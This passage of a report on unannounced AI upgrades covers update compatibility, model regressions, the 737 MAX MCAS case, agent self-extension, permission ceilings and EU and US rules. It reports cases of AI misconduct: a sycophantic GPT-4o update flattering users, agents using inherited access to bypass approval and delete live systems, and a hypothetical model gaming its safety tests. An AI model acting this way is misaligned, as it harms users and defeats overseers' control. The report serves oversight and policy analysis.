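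Compatibility is about 0.98 in this example, since the new model is right on 930 of the 950 patients the old one got right. A high score doesn't guarantee safety, because it counts all cases equally, while the doctor is exposed to the model's errors only where she doesn't check. Bansal and colleagues have a stricter definition that fits her situation better, in which an update is compatible with a particular user if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it.

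Similar harm can occur even if the operator's behaviour doesn't change. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate an update that adds laboratory results to a hospital's risk model. Staff might use such a model to review the 20% of patients with the highest scores. The updated model's top 20% included more of the patients who were later admitted. But among admitted patients who had not yet had laboratory tests, it included only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for a model retrained on the old kinds of data. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Patients with test results had displaced those without. The simulation can't show how many of the displaced patients doctors would have spotted anyway.

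### Evidence from language models

No one appears to have repeated the team experiment with language models. The face-recognition study by Mohanty and colleagues comes closest, and the upgrade in that study was mostly harmless. Researchers working on language models have recently tested instead whether new versions fail where older ones succeeded, and have found that they often do.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of four families of small open models. In the five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old version had solved, out of at most 125 solved.

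On multiple-choice questions, the new failures tended to be on questions the old model had answered with low confidence. On HumanEval, the old model's confidence was little better than chance at predicting the new failures, so an operator who checked only the programs that looked hard would have missed many of them. These models are old, and Sheng and Lu ran them without extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

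*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested newer models, including several Gemini versions from 2026, on grading how relevant passages were to search queries, and compared their grades with human ones. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, accuracy rose, but 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, accuracy fell from about 58% to 37%, and 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong.

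Yu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the old version's correct grades, but their accuracy figures fit only if the percentages are shares of all grades. In that case, GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of its predecessor's correct grades, and the better Flash Lite lost about a tenth. Small updates caused smaller losses, such as 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

The same update could also help one operator and hurt another. GPT-5 Mini did much worse than its predecessor when prompted directly for a grade, but better when prompted to work through a list of questions. A provider that tested only the second prompt would have seen an improvement.

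### Training a new version to avoid new errors

A provider can reduce new errors by changing what it trains the model to minimise. Training normally minimises a loss L, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L + λ · D,

where D equals L if the old version got the case right and 0 if it didn't. The provider chooses λ, which sets how much extra weight new errors carry. With λ = 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as the same mistake on a case it got wrong, so training puts more effort into keeping old successes.

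Making the new model compatible with the old one lowers its accuracy, because a model that has to preserve old successes is less free to adopt a better overall pattern. In the experiments, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but pushing compatibility close to its maximum reduced it much more. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well, partly because the new model can also copy the old one's mistakes.

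A provider can improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by concentrating on the cases a particular user sees. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, gave extra weight to each user's own history. This improved the trade-off by around 20% on average, and by more than 300% for one user, but made it slightly worse for some users. The method also requires the provider to train separate versions, which would be expensive for a large model with thousands of operators.

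### More power for a flight-control system

The best-documented case of harm from a strengthened system involves conventional aircraft software. Boeing gave the 737 MAX heavier engines in a new position. This could tilt the nose too far up, so Boeing added a function called MCAS to push it back down.

A timeline by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) covers how Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handled MCAS. According to *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), Boeing first indicated that MCAS would seldom activate, so the FAA didn't review it in detail. During test flights in 2016, Boeing increased MCAS's power to turn the nose down. The Columbian reports that Boeing wanted it to cover low-speed stalls as well as high-speed ones. Boeing sent the FAA no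 certification documents about the change.

FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful. But American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that key certification engineers and the staff who approved how much training pilots would need told the inspector general they didn't know. Shortly after the change, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the official who approved the removal had not heard about the added power either.

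The two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people (Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020)). Each time, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to climb, as Good Morning America explains. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, between the crashes.

A separate House committee investigation was harsher on Boeing. The Democratic majority's staff wrote its final report, which, according to Business Jet Traveler, found that Boeing had wrongly assumed pilots could overcome a malfunction in MCAS, a system they largely didn't know about, and that data from a single sensor could activate it. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* adds that a warning that the sensors disagreed didn't work on 80% of the fleet, and that Boeing acknowledged this only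 after the first crash.

MCAS differs from an AI upgrade in important ways. Boeing increased its authority without improving its judgement, and did so before airlines flew the plane, so pilots had no habits from a weaker version. The regulator had the outdated picture, since officials approved training and manuals with a less powerful system in mind. Telling pilots would not have fixed the reliance on one sensor, though it would have given them a better chance of recognising what was happening. A full review of the stronger version might have caught that flaw.

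The case also bears on who should judge whether a change is material. In a later audit quoted in The Columbian, the inspector general found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier aircraft. Boeing didn't identify MCAS as one, so the FAA didn't focus on it.

### An update that users preferred

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed most of the company's tests but made the model worse for many people who relied on it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

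OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and trains it to produce more of the high-scoring ones. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this change, combined with others such as those involving memory and fresher data, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

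The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company launched it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

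OpenAI didn't announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it gave too little detail in its release notes. It promised to let problems such as sycophancy and deception block a launch even when the metrics looked good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, to invite some users to try versions early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its record since then is mixed. Five months later, ChatGPT was switching models in sensitive conversations without clearly telling users, but OpenAI did publish the higher error rates of its October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna.

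This update changed the model's manner more than its capability, so it is an imperfect example of a harmful upgrade. It is better evidence that users' approval doesn't reliably show whether an update is good for them. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine and gets warm agreement may rate the answer highly and has no obvious reason to check it.

### Oversight designed for a weaker system

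Operators also limit what a system may do without asking, and they often base these limits on what it can do at the time. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices of up to $1,000 without approval. The agent handles about 20 a day, so the most it could wrongly pay out in a day is about $20,000. After an upgrade it handles 2,000 a day, and the possible daily loss rises to $2 million although nobody has changed its permissions. An employee who reviews every tenth payment now has 200 to read each day instead of 2.

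Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people become worse at supervising agents as the agents do more. Agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which the researchers call approval fatigue. People who rarely do a task themselves gradually lose the skill to spot mistakes in it. Experienced programmers already take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan describes.

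Much of this would also happen with an announced upgrade. Secrecy makes it worse because the operator does not know to reconsider the limits, the number of reviewers or their training.

An upgrade that makes a system better than its supervisor at a task could also cause human review to lower average accuracy rather than raise it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good answers.

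The balance can also shift when people improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the unaided accuracy of people rating AI output rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, showing them an AI's judgements and confidence made them less accurate.

Operators still have reasons to review stronger systems, even though average accuracy doesn't measure them. A reviewer can stop a rare but disastrous action, and somebody needs to answer for a decision. But an operator who doesn't know that the system has changed can't choose sensibly between more review, less review and a different kind.

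### Keeping the benefit of an upgrade

Defenders of upgrades can reply that the harm comes from a poor transition, not from the improvement itself. In the 1,000-patient example, a notice naming the groups on whom the new model fails would let the doctor check those patients and catch all 20 errors. She could also stop checking the 50 patients the model now gets right. Her patients would then be as safe as before, and she might have less work.

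This reply is largely correct, but a useful notice may be hard to write. Announcing that accuracy has risen to 98% could make her trust the model more in the wrong places. The provider may not know which groups to name, and because of update opacity, even experts may be unable to explain the change. Retraining operators has similar limits. Bansal and colleagues point out that experts have little time for repeated training if updates are frequent, and that it may be impossible to produce a summary people can understand. Operators have less to learn with a compatible update, but they depend on the provider to make one.

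Operators can sometimes change how they use a system instead. Siddappa and colleagues restored most or all of the lost places on the hospital's list, with almost no downside, by setting separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results. Sending doubtful cases back to the old model is less dependable. When Sheng and Lu did this with the riskiest 10% of requests, only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model also failed on some requests that the new one would have answered correctly.

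Both of these methods require the operator to know about the update, and the second also requires the provider to keep the old version available. Random checks require neither. If the doctor also checked a random tenth of the 950 patients on whom she trusts the model, she would catch about 2 of the 20 new errors, and would have an 88% chance of catching at least one. She would then know that her understanding of the model was out of date. But she would have to make 95 extra checks, nearly twice as many as she made before. Pilots cannot sample a flight-control system's decisions this way before they depend on them.

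## When an AI agent adds to its own capabilities

An AI agent can become more capable without any update from its provider. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customer emails. The shop lets it look up orders and send replies, which it writes one at a time. When a flood at the warehouse delays 4,000 orders, the agent writes a short program that sends one message to everyone on a list, and saves the program for later. It can now send mass mailings, a capability the shop never asked for.

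The example is hypothetical, but being able to email many people does give an agent more power than being able to email one. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that choose more powerful tools than a task needs, puts emailing one recipient at privilege level 3 and emailing many at level 4.

### What agents can add in current products

The saved program is a skill. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill as a file of instructions plus any accompanying scripts and reference documents, in a format that Anthropic introduced. Unlike a prompt, which applies once, an installed skill stays in effect until the user removes it, according to *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026). An agent may act differently each time it runs the same skill, so someone who has read the file still can't be sure what the agent will do.

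People write many skills themselves. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to base a skill on a procedure they have already done by hand. But *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes systems in which the agent writes, tests and registers its own skills with no human involved. *Project Think*, a commercial toolkit from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, includes agents that write their own tools while running. These agents can also download packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

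A package can give an agent many more capabilities than it needed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a coding agent installs a package, it can do anything the package can do. A browser agent that adds an extension may gain access to the cookies that keep its user logged in.

Memory can raise capability too, depending on what the agent remembers. A customer's name adds little, but a note on how to fill in a courier's claim form may let the agent complete claims that used to fail. Some agents can also edit their own standing instructions. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) draws on a running agent called Aineko, which can rewrite the files that describe its character.

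### Agents that rewrite their own code

Research systems go further. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent that writes modified versions of its own code. The system tests each version and keeps the successful ones as starting points for further versions. However, a fixed procedure written by people produces the instructions for each improvement.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable as well. Each agent is one program with two parts, one that does the task and one that rewrites the whole program, including itself. In every round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent produces a modified version of itself, which the system tests and adds to the archive.

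| System and test | Starting agent | After self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, programming (Polyglot) | 0.142 | 0.307 |
| Hyperagents, programming (Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Hyperagents, predicting which papers a conference accepted | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Hyperagents, designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The Hyperagents figures are medians of five runs. The gain on conference papers looks larger than it is, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. For comparison, an existing human-built agent scored 0.630 on that task, and a standard reward function scored 0.348 on the robot test. The self-improving agents therefore beat human designs by much less than they beat their own starting point, which the researchers had deliberately kept simple.

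Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. The agents practised designing rewards that taught a four-legged robot to walk forward, but the final test was to get its body as high as possible. The improved agents nearly always designed rewards that made it jump, although nothing in their practice had involved jumping. Agents that had improved on the paper and robot tasks were also much better than the original agent at building a system that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

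The underlying model stayed frozen. The gains came from the code, checklists and stored knowledge around it, and agents in current products can add much the same things. This is a good reason to take self-extension seriously even when the weights never change. But the research agents had 80 or 100 rounds of scored tests to learn from, and a shop's email agent has nothing like that. The researchers also wanted the improvement, ran the agents in a sandbox and supervised them, so none of this was covert.

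### Permission that outlasts the agent it was given to

When the shop gave its agent permission to send email, the agent wrote one reply at a time. The same permission now covers mass mailings, because the email system checks only whether the agent may send. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the term "authorization continuity" for the question of when a permission should remain valid after a change in the agent or its task.

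They separate an agent's competence (what it can work out) from its affordances (what its tools let it do) and its authority (what the surrounding system permits). The new skill gives the shop agent another affordance without changing its competence. Its formal authority is also unchanged, but its mistakes now spread further. If the agent gives the wrong delivery date in a single reply, it misleads one customer, and an employee who reads a sample of replies may catch the error before it happens again. In a mass mailing, all 4,000 customers get the wrong date before anyone reads a sample.

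A permission can go out of date even if the agent gains no new tool:

- A coding agent with permission to fix a failing test may go on to publish the code. Every part of the agent is the same, but the consequences of a mistake are more serious.
- The maker of a tool may change what it does but keep its name.
- An agent may save text from a web page as a rule for itself, so that a stranger's words influence what it does weeks later.

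Checking an agent's list of tools therefore isn't enough, though new tools are the most visible warning sign. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. They recommend that someone approve the agent again at that point.

### Drift and old permissions in 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns in 695 incidents from two public databases. In 56 of them, about 8%, an agent's behaviour had drifted over repeated use from its intended role or from what its user wanted. A person was involved at each step in 43 of the 56, and the drift in these cases came most often from adaptation, meaning the agent carried something over from earlier exchanges. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, began to post racist abuse within 16 hours of its release as it adapted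 to what users sent it. In the other 13 cases, the agents worked more independently. In one, a Claude model ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept talking it into discounts until it set prices to zero and the business went broke.

These cases are good evidence that an agent can change a great deal in use without an update, but weak evidence about gains in capability, because Tay and the vending agent became worse at their jobs. An agent that quietly became better at its job would rarely appear in a database of incidents. Wang and colleagues also warn that their counts cover publicly reported failures and don't measure how often such failures happen.

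The study has more direct evidence on outdated permissions. In 44 incidents, access or authority granted for one purpose extended to other purposes. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud division assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Kiro had not added to its own capabilities, but Amazon had given that access to a person, and the approval rule failed when software used it.

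### Why a test of a fixed model loses force

Safety testers normally examine a model whose weights stay fixed until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the weights kept changing as people used the model, a process researchers call continual learning.

Its example is an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from every suggestion that users accept or reject. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and over six months it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of them turn out to have a good reason for asking, so CodeBot gradually learns to refuse less. Nobody has attacked it or decided to change it, but the test report no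 longer describes the current model. Further learning could also erase some of its safety training, because the same weights hold both its skills and its refusals.

Testing CodeBot continuously would help somewhat, but if CodeBot also learned from the tests, it might get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

The most advanced models were not yet learning continually on this scale when the Initiative published its argument in January 2026. The argument applies in a weaker form to models with frozen weights, because the model itself is unchanged since testing but the skills and memory around it have changed. In the Hyperagents results, better software around the same frozen model more than tripled its programming score, which suggests how much such changes can matter.

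Changes outside the weights should be easier to undo. An operator can delete a harmful document from an agent's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The operator still has to find every place where the agent stored the change. Tallam gave a small GPT-4.1 model instructions to be decisive instead of cautious, let it build up memories under them, and then restored the original instructions. Another model scored how decisive its answers were. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 under the new instructions and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. The test covered only five tasks. Since the weights had not changed, deleting the memories as well would presumably have removed the rest, but an operator who checked only the instructions would have thought the agent was back to normal.

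### What each remedy costs

There are four main ways to stop an old permission from covering a changed agent, and each makes the agent somewhat less useful.

| Remedy | What would happen to the bulk-email skill | Cost to usefulness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each addition | A person reviews the skill before the agent can use it | The agent has to wait, and people may stop reading the requests | A new stage of a task that needs no new tool |
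| Record of the configuration | The agent no longer matches the record, so its permission lapses | Harmless changes also stop the agent | A tool that changes behind the same name |
| Expiring permissions | The agent has to ask again after a set time | Long tasks stop partway | Anything the agent does before the deadline |
| Re-testing | Tests may reveal that the agent can send mass mailings | Every round takes time and money | Abilities that the tests don't cover |

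*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent be allowed to change a skill it has loaded only if a person approves. The system logs every request, and an approved version has to pass verification again before the next session. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes a similar process for new skills, with an automated search for undeclared effects, then tests and a digital signature.

This would work well for an agent that writes one skill a week. If it writes ten an hour, approval fatigue is likely. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a broad permission can hide a change in what the agent does and frequent requests interrupt the work. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping requests for consequential actions and showing the reviewer exactly what the agent wants to do. For example, "Send this message to 4,000 customers?" is much more useful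 to a reviewer than "Allow the email tool?"

Approval also has to come before the action. Wang and colleagues report that a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. It used an access token issued for managing web domains.

An operator can require approval for actions that have a certain effect, instead of reviewing every skill. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to a customer-support agent that issues refunds, requiring approval for any action that pays out money, whichever tool the agent uses. The shop could require approval for any message to more than 50 people. This rule would catch the mass mailing even if nobody at the shop knew the skill existed.

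*A record of the configuration.* A system can calculate a hash, like the ones Replicate uses for its deployments, from an agent's instructions, model, tools and memory. If any of these changes, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses its permissions until someone renews them. If the shop's agent saves a note after each of its 200 daily conversations, someone has to renew its permissions 200 times a day. Leaving memory out of the hash avoids these renewals, but also lets the agent save a new rule for itself without triggering a review. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the system recalculates an agent's authority only after changes that affect the reasons for trusting it.

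Claude Code already uses expiring permissions in one place. A skill can approve certain tools in advance, but the approval lasts only until the user's next message. The skill's instructions stay in the conversation and can keep influencing the agent for the rest of the session. Expiry limits how long an unnoticed change can have an effect, but it would not have stopped the shop's agent from writing the skill and using it the same afternoon.

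*Re-testing* is the only one of the four that measures what the agent can now do. It is also the slowest. The shop could save money by re-testing only when the configuration record shows a significant change.

### A ceiling that the agent cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang combine several of these ideas. When an operator grants a permission, it sets a ceiling B, which is the full set of effects the agent may ever have under that permission. It also lists the kinds of change that the permission survives. At any time t, the agent's active authority is

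P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B,

which means whatever the system proposes to allow at that moment, minus anything outside the ceiling.

Suppose the shop's ceiling includes looking up orders, emailing one customer, and emailing up to 50 at once, but only the first two are active at the start. The agent then writes its bulk-email skill. If the shop's list of permitted changes doesn't include new skills, the permission is suspended. If it does, the agent may earn the right to email 50 people by meeting conditions the shop set in advance, such as a record of accurate replies. It can't earn the right to email 4,000, however good its record. The agent produces much of that record itself, so if good performance raised the ceiling, the agent could help expand its own power.

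Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling as long as a monitor outside its control checks every action and correctly judges what each one could do. The proof doesn't show that the agent's actions are what the operator wanted, and nobody has yet measured how often such a system would interrupt useful work. The ceiling is also hard to set, because one that is too high protects very little and one that is too low keeps stopping the agent.

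The checks take time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a thorough check could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session. Checking 200 calls at 100 milliseconds each would add 20 seconds. That delay hardly matters for an agent handling customer emails, but it could matter a lot for one that has to react quickly.

### When nobody decided on the upgrade

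The provider chose to build an agent that can save its own programs, and the shop chose to use it. The arguments about permission, consent and disclosure can apply to those choices, even though neither the provider nor the shop decided that the agent should be able to send mass mailings.

The permissive view works well for small additions, since an agent that has to ask before it notes a customer's preferred delivery time is not much use. It works badly for larger ones. Part of the case for letting providers make changes freely is that they test and maintain what they release, but nobody has tested a skill that an agent has just written.

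Disclosure normally requires someone who knows about the change and can announce it. When an agent adds to its own capabilities, software could instead record every new skill, package and edited instruction, with a date, in a log the agent can't alter. This would take little effort and be more complete than most changelogs. It would also help people work out what happened in an incident, and whether the changes amounted to a "substantial modification" under EU law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines that boundary. But a log only helps the operator if someone reads it, and by then the agent may have used the new ability.

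The consent view fits best if operators can consent in advance. A ceiling with a list of permitted changes largely meets the conditions for advance consent to provider updates, because it is specific and the operator knows its limits beforehand and can withdraw it. The shop can decide that its agent may never email more than 50 people at once, even if it doesn't foresee that the agent will write a bulk-email skill. Most operators could not build the monitor that enforces this limit, so the provider would have to supply it.

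A ceiling on effects is much less useful for agents that act mainly through what they say. If a mental-health assistant learned from its users and began to give different advice, it would still be sending one message at a time to one person, well within any ceiling its operator had set. The operator would discover the change only by testing the advice repeatedly.

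## What laws, standards and company policies require

Legislators wrote most of the rules that apply to unannounced upgrades with other problems in mind, such as unsafe products, unfair contracts and catastrophic accidents. So the rules mainly cover changes that make a system worse, riskier or different in purpose. Few require a provider to tell a business customer that a hosted model has improved, and hardly any let the customer refuse the upgrade.

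### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before a company sells one, it must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

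Suppose a company builds a CV-screening tool on a hosted model, and the provider replaces the model with a better version under the same name. The tool now ranks applicants correctly 90% of the time instead of 85%. This is probably not a substantial modification, because the tool's purpose is the same and it presumably still meets the requirements. If the company also used the better model to have the tool interview applicants, the purpose would change and the tool would need a new assessment first. But for most high-risk uses the company carries out the assessment itself, so even then the change would not need an outsider's approval.

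According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the changes that can fall outside this definition include retraining, recalibration and shifts in accuracy for particular groups. A company can also keep planned changes outside the definition by describing them in the original assessment, but it must then mention them in its instructions to customers.

Nannini and colleagues explain that under the Act, the provider of a hosted model has duties for the model, and the company that builds a tool on it has duties for the whole system. The company in the example is therefore responsible for a change it did not make and may not know about. Article 25(4) helps somewhat by requiring a written agreement with suppliers about the information and technical access the company needs. A company could use that agreement to demand notice of upgrades, though a small customer of a large provider may not have the bargaining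 power.

The Act as adopted applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products, so a company needs to check which date applies to its system.

### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires a provider to keep up-to-date documentation of what its model can and can't do, and to make it available to companies that build on the model. The provider should therefore document a large gain in capability eventually. But Article 53 sets no deadline for updating the documentation and doesn't require the provider to alert anyone. An organisation that only uses a finished chatbot has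 no right to these documents.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines cover a different situation, in which one company modifies another's model. The company making the change also becomes a provider, with duties limited to its modification, if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

Few upgrades come near that threshold. In the cases Davidson and colleagues reviewed, any extra training would typically have had to be more than 33 times as large to count. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and misses many changes to the system around the weights. It also doesn't apply when the original provider retrains its own model, because the Commission treats that as further development of the same model.

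### The Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to covering how providers raise a model's capability. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the EU AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories must give the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable.

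The company has to update this report if something materially undermines the explanation. The code's examples include capability changes from further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new risk assessment and the report update before releasing it. With some exceptions, it also has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, which helps to catch small gains that add up.

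However, the report goes to the AI Office. Companies publish at most a summary, and operators are not notified and have no say. The code also covers only large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If an upgrade made a model much better at reading X-rays but didn't increase any of these risks, the company might not have to update anything.

Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to demonstrate their compliance to the Commission in another way.

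### Consumers' right to hear about changes

EU consumers have a clearer right than businesses to be told about some changes to a digital service. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, which has applied to new contracts since 2022, covers services supplied over time. A company may make changes, including improvements, that go beyond keeping the service as promised only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company clearly informs the consumer. The directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money, which would include many free chatbot accounts.

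If a change harms consumers' use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must tell them reasonably far in advance, in a form they can keep, such as an email. They can end the contract without charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. They don't have this right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised.

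Suppose a language-learning app gets a better AI tutor. The company has to tell learners, but they can't object if the tutor is simply better. If the new tutor no longer taught Polish, people learning Polish could leave. The rule is harder to apply to a tutor that is better on average but now teaches some Polish grammar wrongly, because the learners and the company may both fail to notice within 30 days.

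The directive protects only consumers. If the tutor runs on a hosted model, the app company has to tell its learners about changes that the model's provider may not have disclosed to the company. Article 19 doesn't cover changes that only keep the service as promised, such as security fixes.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, developers must publish a transparency report. The report covers basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

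SB 53 lets these larger developers decide what "substantially modified" means, but each must explain in its published safety framework how it decides. Outsiders can criticise the criterion, but a developer can choose one that few updates meet. The report doesn't have to include capability scores from before and after the change, and nobody outside the company can use it to block a release.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach, including the requirement that developers publish information when they release a substantially modified model. The main difference is the deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is generally 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

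### Quiet changes to terms of service

US federal law also bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a staff post, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned AI companies against loosening their privacy commitments and telling customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. The post cited the case of Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics. The FTC charged the company with breaking the law by changing its privacy policy to let it share customers' data, without telling them or getting their consent.

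The post is about data, so it applies more directly to an edited privacy assurance, like the one in Chrome's settings, than to a better model. But the same reasoning applies to other broken promises. A provider that promised a snapshot would never change and then secretly replaced its weights would have misled its customers, even if the new weights were better.

Most providers make no such promise, and their terms usually allow changes. The FTC would then have to argue that the upgrade itself was unfair, which requires substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. An upgrade that helps most customers would rarely meet that test. An operator that wants legal protection against silent changes is therefore better off getting a specific promise in its contract.

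### A change plan for a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a significant change to a medical device. Since 2022, federal law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

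Imagine software that flags chest X-rays with a possible collapsed lung so that a radiologist looks at them first. At approval it catches 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly passes over 92% of the other X-rays. Its plan might work as follows:

1. **The company describes the changes.** It wants to retrain the software on new images and support two more makes of X-ray machine. It can't include detecting pneumonia, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.
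2. **It writes the protocol.** This sets out where the new images will come from, how the company will keep them apart from the test images, and what a new version has to achieve. Here, neither figure may fall, either overall or for any listed age group or machine.
3. **It assesses the risks.** For example, images from the new machines could make the software less accurate on the old ones. The company explains how its tests would reveal this.
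4. **The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.** It can reject the plan or ask for changes.
5. **The company retrains and tests the software.** If a new version scores 94% and 93%, and no group does worse, the company can release it without another submission. If it scores 96% and 90%, the company can't release it under the plan, even though it catches more collapsed lungs.
6. **The company records the change and informs users.** It updates the labelling, which describes the device and its performance, in the way the plan sets out.

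The plan lets the company improve the device quickly while the regulator decides the limits. Hospitals cannot veto the updates. The plan also has a weakness known from research on compatibility, because a new version that scores 94% may miss some collapsed lungs that the old one caught. A company could add a limit on such new errors to the protocol.

This approach suits a manufacturer that controls its own model. A manufacturer whose device runs on someone else's hosted model can't promise how that model will be retrained, so it would need either a fixed snapshot of it or a supplier willing to follow the plan.

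### Software updates for cars

UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires authorities to certify the manufacturer's whole process for managing updates, whereas the FDA approves particular changes in advance. The certificate lasts up to three years.

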